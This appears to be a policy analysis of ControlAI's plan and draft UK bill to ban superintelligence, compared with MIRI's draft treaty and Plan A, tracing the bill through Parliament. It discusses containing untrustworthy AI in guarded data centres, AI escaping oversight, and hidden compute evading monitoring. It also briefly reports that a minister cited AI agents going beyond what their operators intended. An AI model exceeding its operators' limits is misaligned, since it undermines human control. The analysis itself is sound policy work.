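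AI has become much better at proving theorems since that interview, so the main difficulty now is probably writing the specification rather than finding the proofs. "This program never divides by zero" is easy to express in mathematics. It is harder to express "this model will not help anyone make a pathogen", because whether a model's answer helps depends on what people already know and what they do with it.

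Before deploying a more powerful system, its developer would have to say what it could do, what it could not do and how it might fail. Miotti would let the developer choose the method, such as examining the model's internal workings or showing that its training data contained no chemistry. He did not say how strong the evidence must be or who would decide that the science was ready. Even then, the goal would be "transformative" AI that remains a tool. Miotti doubts that anyone could reliably set limits on a full superintelligence, so Phase 2 would not obviously lead to the end of the ban.

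### Why the United States and China would join

Miotti argues in a 2026 essay that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its security forces. MIRI agrees, but calls the race a coordination problem because more capable AI does bring benefits. A government that doesn't want superintelligence may still want AI slightly better than its rival's, and since nobody can yet measure where the danger begins, it can always tell itself that one more step is safe.

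A government might also refuse because it doubts the danger, or because it accepts the danger but expects its rival to cheat. Inspections can help only with the fear of cheating. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the plan in *AI #84* for asking what would be enough, but wrote that it would still need to address the game theory and the international side.

The precedents Miotti cites are mixed. Nuclear inspections work, but the non-proliferation treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons, while the plan's treaty would require the leading countries to stop their own projects. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because it bans the weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. Miotti also said that the US, China and Russia had all banned human cloning, but Congress has debated a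 federal ban several times without passing one.

The AI Futures Project spent a lot of time on why China might agree to its own proposal, Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of Plan A's text, China shares many American worries about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. That argument is plausible, but it also means the United States has a reason to refuse, because a tie would erase its lead. Plan A's scenario avoids this problem by assuming a wise American president.

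The best argument for persuading Washington is probably that its lead is worth less than it looks. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft agreement, the speaker says that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. If so, the United States would give up very little by stopping. But this will persuade only a president who already thinks those problems are serious. Miotti himself sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

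### Two later plans

MIRI's November 2025 draft and Plan A both depend on an agreement between the United States and China and on chip tracking. They differ from *A Narrow Path* mainly in what they allow once these are in place.

| | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No superintelligence; licences for large training runs | No training above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring above 10^22 | A shared ceiling on AI abilities, raised over time |
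| Who may build the most advanced AI | GUARD | Nobody may exceed the limit | Companies in jointly monitored data centres |
| Duration | At least 20 years | Until development is safe | Superintelligence in about 2040 |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published their draft as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its training limit matches the cap Miotti proposed in 2023. A data centre at the brief's licensing limit could reach the training limit in about four months. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence, so that better algorithms do not weaken the limit. *A Narrow Path* restricts such research less directly, mainly by stopping AI systems from doing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their approach the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry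 and financial markets would suffer.

The draft has no fixed end date. MIRI had already said in its *October 2024 Newsletter* that it was sceptical of a fixed-length moratorium and would prefer to halt until humanity was ready, though it liked that ControlAI was thinking in decades. Miotti treats 20 years as a minimum, which narrows the difference between the two positions.

Plan A departs much further from *A Narrow Path*. The US and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. Companies would keep training stronger models there, up to a shared limit on capability, and anyone in the world could use them. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause development at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and spend about ten years using those systems to work out how to make AI reliably do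 what people intend. *A Narrow Path* would forbid this work because it would involve AIs improving AIs. Plan A accepts the risk, arguing that guarded data centres can contain AI at that level even if it is not fully trustworthy, though it would not rely on the same methods to contain a superintelligence.

They also think that going too slowly is dangerous, partly because agreements break down and countries could hide chips. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. A training run that takes one month on all of a country's chips would take more than five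 years on 1.5% of them. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, the hidden chips could match the original full stock in about two and a half years, so the AI Futures Project must be assuming much slower progress.

Miotti shares some of this worry, and warned in his June 2026 essay that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible "within a few years". He meant this as a reason to sign a treaty quickly, but it is also a serious problem for a treaty that has to last 20 years. Plan A aims to achieve the agreement's goals before monitoring fails, and MIRI's draft aims to slow the research that would make monitoring fail. *A Narrow Path* relies largely on its ban on AIs improving AIs to slow that research, but human researchers could keep finding better algorithms without breaking the ban.

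## How the plan became ControlAI's requests to the UK Parliament

In 2025, ControlAI began taking the plan's policies to lawmakers country by country, in a campaign it calls the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). In Britain it has since offered parliamentarians a policy brief, a short statement to sign, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill and a complete bill banning superintelligence.

The brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is the closest to the plan, with its four bans and three licences. ControlAI wanted the regulator to be the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. According to the brief, the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, and Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, had said Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory.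 ControlAI could therefore present much of its scheme as what ministers had already agreed to. But the brief leaves out the international half of the plan, with no mention of a treaty, GUARD or the 20-year period, although *A Narrow Path* argues that one country's laws cannot prevent superintelligence.

The campaign statement asks for much less. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wrote on PoliticsHome that he had joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. An MP can hold both views without supporting a ban, a licence or a limit on compute, so the coalition's size is better evidence of concern about AI than of support for the plan.

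Sobel also worked with the group on a "kill switch" amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order British data centres to shut down, as a last resort, in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The amendment includes the plan's shutdown power but not its licences, through which the government would have learned which systems to worry about. It also could not stop a model running outside Britain, such as in Texas. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists what the cybersecurity bill will do for data centres and does not mention a kill switch.

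The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's earlier definitions compared AI with human intelligence, whereas this one describes what AI could do to a state. A regulator would not have to test whether a machine is more intelligent than people "in general tasks", but a judge might find it no easier to decide what upends international stability.

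ControlAI took the same approach in its draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which drops a good deal of the plan.

| | 2024 plan | 2025 UK brief | 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI beyond all humans combined | AI beyond human intelligence in general tasks | AI that can defeat the state's authorities |
| Licences | Yes | Three kinds | None |
| Compute | Licensing thresholds | Licensing thresholds | No thresholds; suppliers keep records |
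| Unbounded AI | Ban | Ban | Compulsory precautions in training |
| AI that breaks out | Ban | Ban | No separate offence |
| AIs improving AIs | Ban for "found systems" | Ban for any AI | Ban unless a person approves each stage |
| Treaty | Yes | No | Ministers must seek one |
| Joint laboratory | GUARD | No | No |
| Duration | At least 20 years | Not stated | No end date |

### Superintelligence and its precursors

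According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI write the draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Clause 3 of the bill defines superintelligence (ASI) as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

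A system that outclassed every living scientist would be legal under this definition if it posed no such threat. But the definition could also cover AI well short of superintelligence. "Circumvent" is a weak requirement, so a hacking tool that helped criminals evade the police and black out a city might qualify. Unlike the amendment, clause 3 does not require the AI to act autonomously.

Nobody can check for superintelligence until it exists, so the draft also regulates three kinds of "ASI precursor":

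- Clause 4 covers resources. The Home Secretary must list compute and may add others.
- Clause 5 covers skills that an AI can use without meaningful human direction. These are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
- Clause 6 covers "accelerants", which are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one ControlAI names is automated AI research.

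Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or recklessly. Work designed to make an AI materially better at one of the four skills counts as helping. It is no defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, or that the company was following a voluntary safety code.

Under clause 8, recklessness means taking a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have taken. If a company trained a general model on more computer code and found that the model had become much better at breaking into networks, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. The company would then have to rebut that presumption or show that it had been careful. Evidence that it could control a superintelligence would not help, because the court would consider only precautions meant to avoid building one.

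Under clause 13, the Home Secretary would set minimum precautions, which must include filtering dangerous material out of training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. The minister would have to explain to Parliament why these precautions are adequate and review that explanation at least every six months. The clause partly replaces the plan's ban on unbounded AI, but the minister would have to make the safety argument that the plan demanded from each developer. This is more workable, but it means that no model would have to pass any check before release.

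### The ban on automated research

Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue an accelerant intentionally, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence. It is the successor to the plan's ban on AIs improving AIs but is much narrower. It applies only if an AI determines or materially influences the direction or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each "material stage".

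A company might ask an AI agent to find a better way of training its next model. The plan would forbid this with or without human approval. Clause 14 allows it if a researcher approves the experiments the agent proposes and the agent comes back for approval before the next stage, but not if the agent chooses its own experiments overnight and builds on the results.

This would let companies keep using AI in research, which addresses the complaint that the plan's version was too burdensome to pass. But an engineer who approved everything without reading it might satisfy clause 6, because the clause lacks clause 5's wording that disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement. Much of the AI-led research that companies now report takes place under human supervision, so the effect of clause 6 depends heavily on whether such approval counts.

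Clause 14 also has no effect until the Home Secretary lists automated research in regulations. The draft requires this but sets no deadline, so a reluctant minister could take a long time. It does set a six-month deadline for setting up whistleblower protection and emergency plans.

### Would it ban today's AI?

A similar bill in the United States has already drawn the objection that its definitions cover existing models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

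The American bill lists six "precursor" traits and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of them. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors also attributed another listed trait, hacking, to current models. By their description, the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

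The objection is weaker against the British draft, which does not ban owning or using a model merely because it has a precursor skill. An existing model could stay on the market unless it met the definition in clause 3, but developers could not try to make its successor better at any of the four skills, which would in effect freeze those skills at their current level.

The drawback of this is clearest in cybersecurity. A security company may train a model to break into networks so that its clients can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. Clause 7 would treat this as work designed to improve a precursor skill, and the company's good intentions would be no defence. The clause binds the Crown, so the government's cyber agencies would face the same rule while other countries' agencies carried on. An exemption for supervised defensive work would solve much of this problem, but surprisingly,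 ControlAI did not include one.

### Enforcement without licences

The draft has no licensing system and no FLOP cap, so a developer could start a training run of any size without permission. This avoids thresholds that become outdated as algorithms improve, but the government may learn about a dangerous project late. Also, without a licence to confirm that it may go ahead, a company acting in good faith could find out in court that it should have stopped.

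The government would rely mainly on compute suppliers to find such projects. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would designate the important suppliers, who would have to record their customers, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report suspected offences.

Clause 25 would then let inspectors enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems. They could stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. Under clause 26, the Home Secretary could suspend an activity that seems likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. Clause 29 would also allow the Home Secretary to give an emergency direction to a company that had done nothing wrong, if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of a precursor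 skill. The direction would last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension would have no maximum length. The draft sets out no appeal against either measure, so a company would have to seek ordinary judicial review.

Individuals who commit the main offences could go to prison for life. For companies, clause 17 sets a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a firm with a turnover of £2 billion, those limits would be £200 million and about £274,000 a day. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally their destruction.

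The draft still needs some proofreading. For example, clause 20 sets a penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

A more serious limit is that the law would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. It could cover Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but not a company that did all its work in California. Clause 32 therefore requires the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, and clause 33 requires ministerial meetings with other countries at least twice a year. The law cannot, however, force the US or China to agree to anything.

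### The bill in Parliament

ControlAI had allies in the House of Lords before it had a bill. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, Lady Neville-Jones said a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko said it was unenforceable and wanted the government to consider giving AISI the legal power to test models. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "frankly, our only hope". Three weeks earlier, also according to Parallel Parliament, another peer had urged the government to prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion a treaty.

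Hunt's most interesting precedent was the committee on embryo research led by Baroness Warnock. It proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, and the rule later helped set a global standard. This is a good argument for legislating early, but Britain has less control over AI development than it had over its own embryo laboratories, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

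Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September, under a rule that gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. A day earlier, in *Artificial intelligence update*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) had told MPs about several cases that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself.

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The list spans the main parties, but it is little more than half as long as the list of people who support binding regulation. Some of the others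 may have missed the letter, but a ban is also a much bigger request than regulation.

An MP can introduce a bill in this way with only a title and publish the text later. The aim Stan quotes from Sobel's bill matches the opening of ControlAI's draft almost word for word. The law firm Pinsent Masons' news report *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also says ControlAI drew up the bill. The draft is therefore the best guide to what Sobel wants, though he could change it before MPs debate it.

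Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first proper debate on a bill, for 13 November. The bill very probably got no debate that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a discussion on 19 November, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. Such bills usually go undebated because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) notes that bills without government support have little chance of becoming law, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel argues that his bill will force the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

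### The government's response

The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach. On 28 September, it explained its policy more fully when Lord Wood of Anfield answered a question from Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter. Wood said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI shares information about the most advanced models with its foreign counterparts (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

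This makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can check before hospitals buy it. But it does not address the argument for the bill, because a company could lose control of a system during development, before the system had any users for a regulator to protect.

Ministers did not rule out doing more. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that they were "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, and Narayan told a Commons committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliamentarians also disagree about the risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights'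 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also called for new legislation, but focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI.

On 18 November, the committee that Narayan wrote to, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own proposals in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identifies ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of safety evidence before release, controls on training and containment, legal powers to examine models, and any power to stop a deployment. The committee recommends new legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and it has begun gathering evidence on a global convention. None of the five approaches it sets out is a ban on superintelligence. The proposals are much closer to ControlAI's 2025 brief than to its bill, which suggests that ControlAI may have given up on a regulator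 just as influential MPs were becoming interested in something like one.

Burnham's position had also changed by 30 November, when he told senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. The signatories of the September letter had asked him to use the presidency in a similar way. But he did not propose a ban, even on the self-improvement he had warned about.

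ControlAI's share of the credit for this is hard to judge. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister attributes the change to a letter from AISI and to conversations with other leaders and the AI companies. He also mentions a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks, with more reports in November than in the previous six months combined. All of this might have persuaded him without any campaign. Still, getting a bill before the Commons and persuading 15 former ministers to support it is a lot for such a small group.
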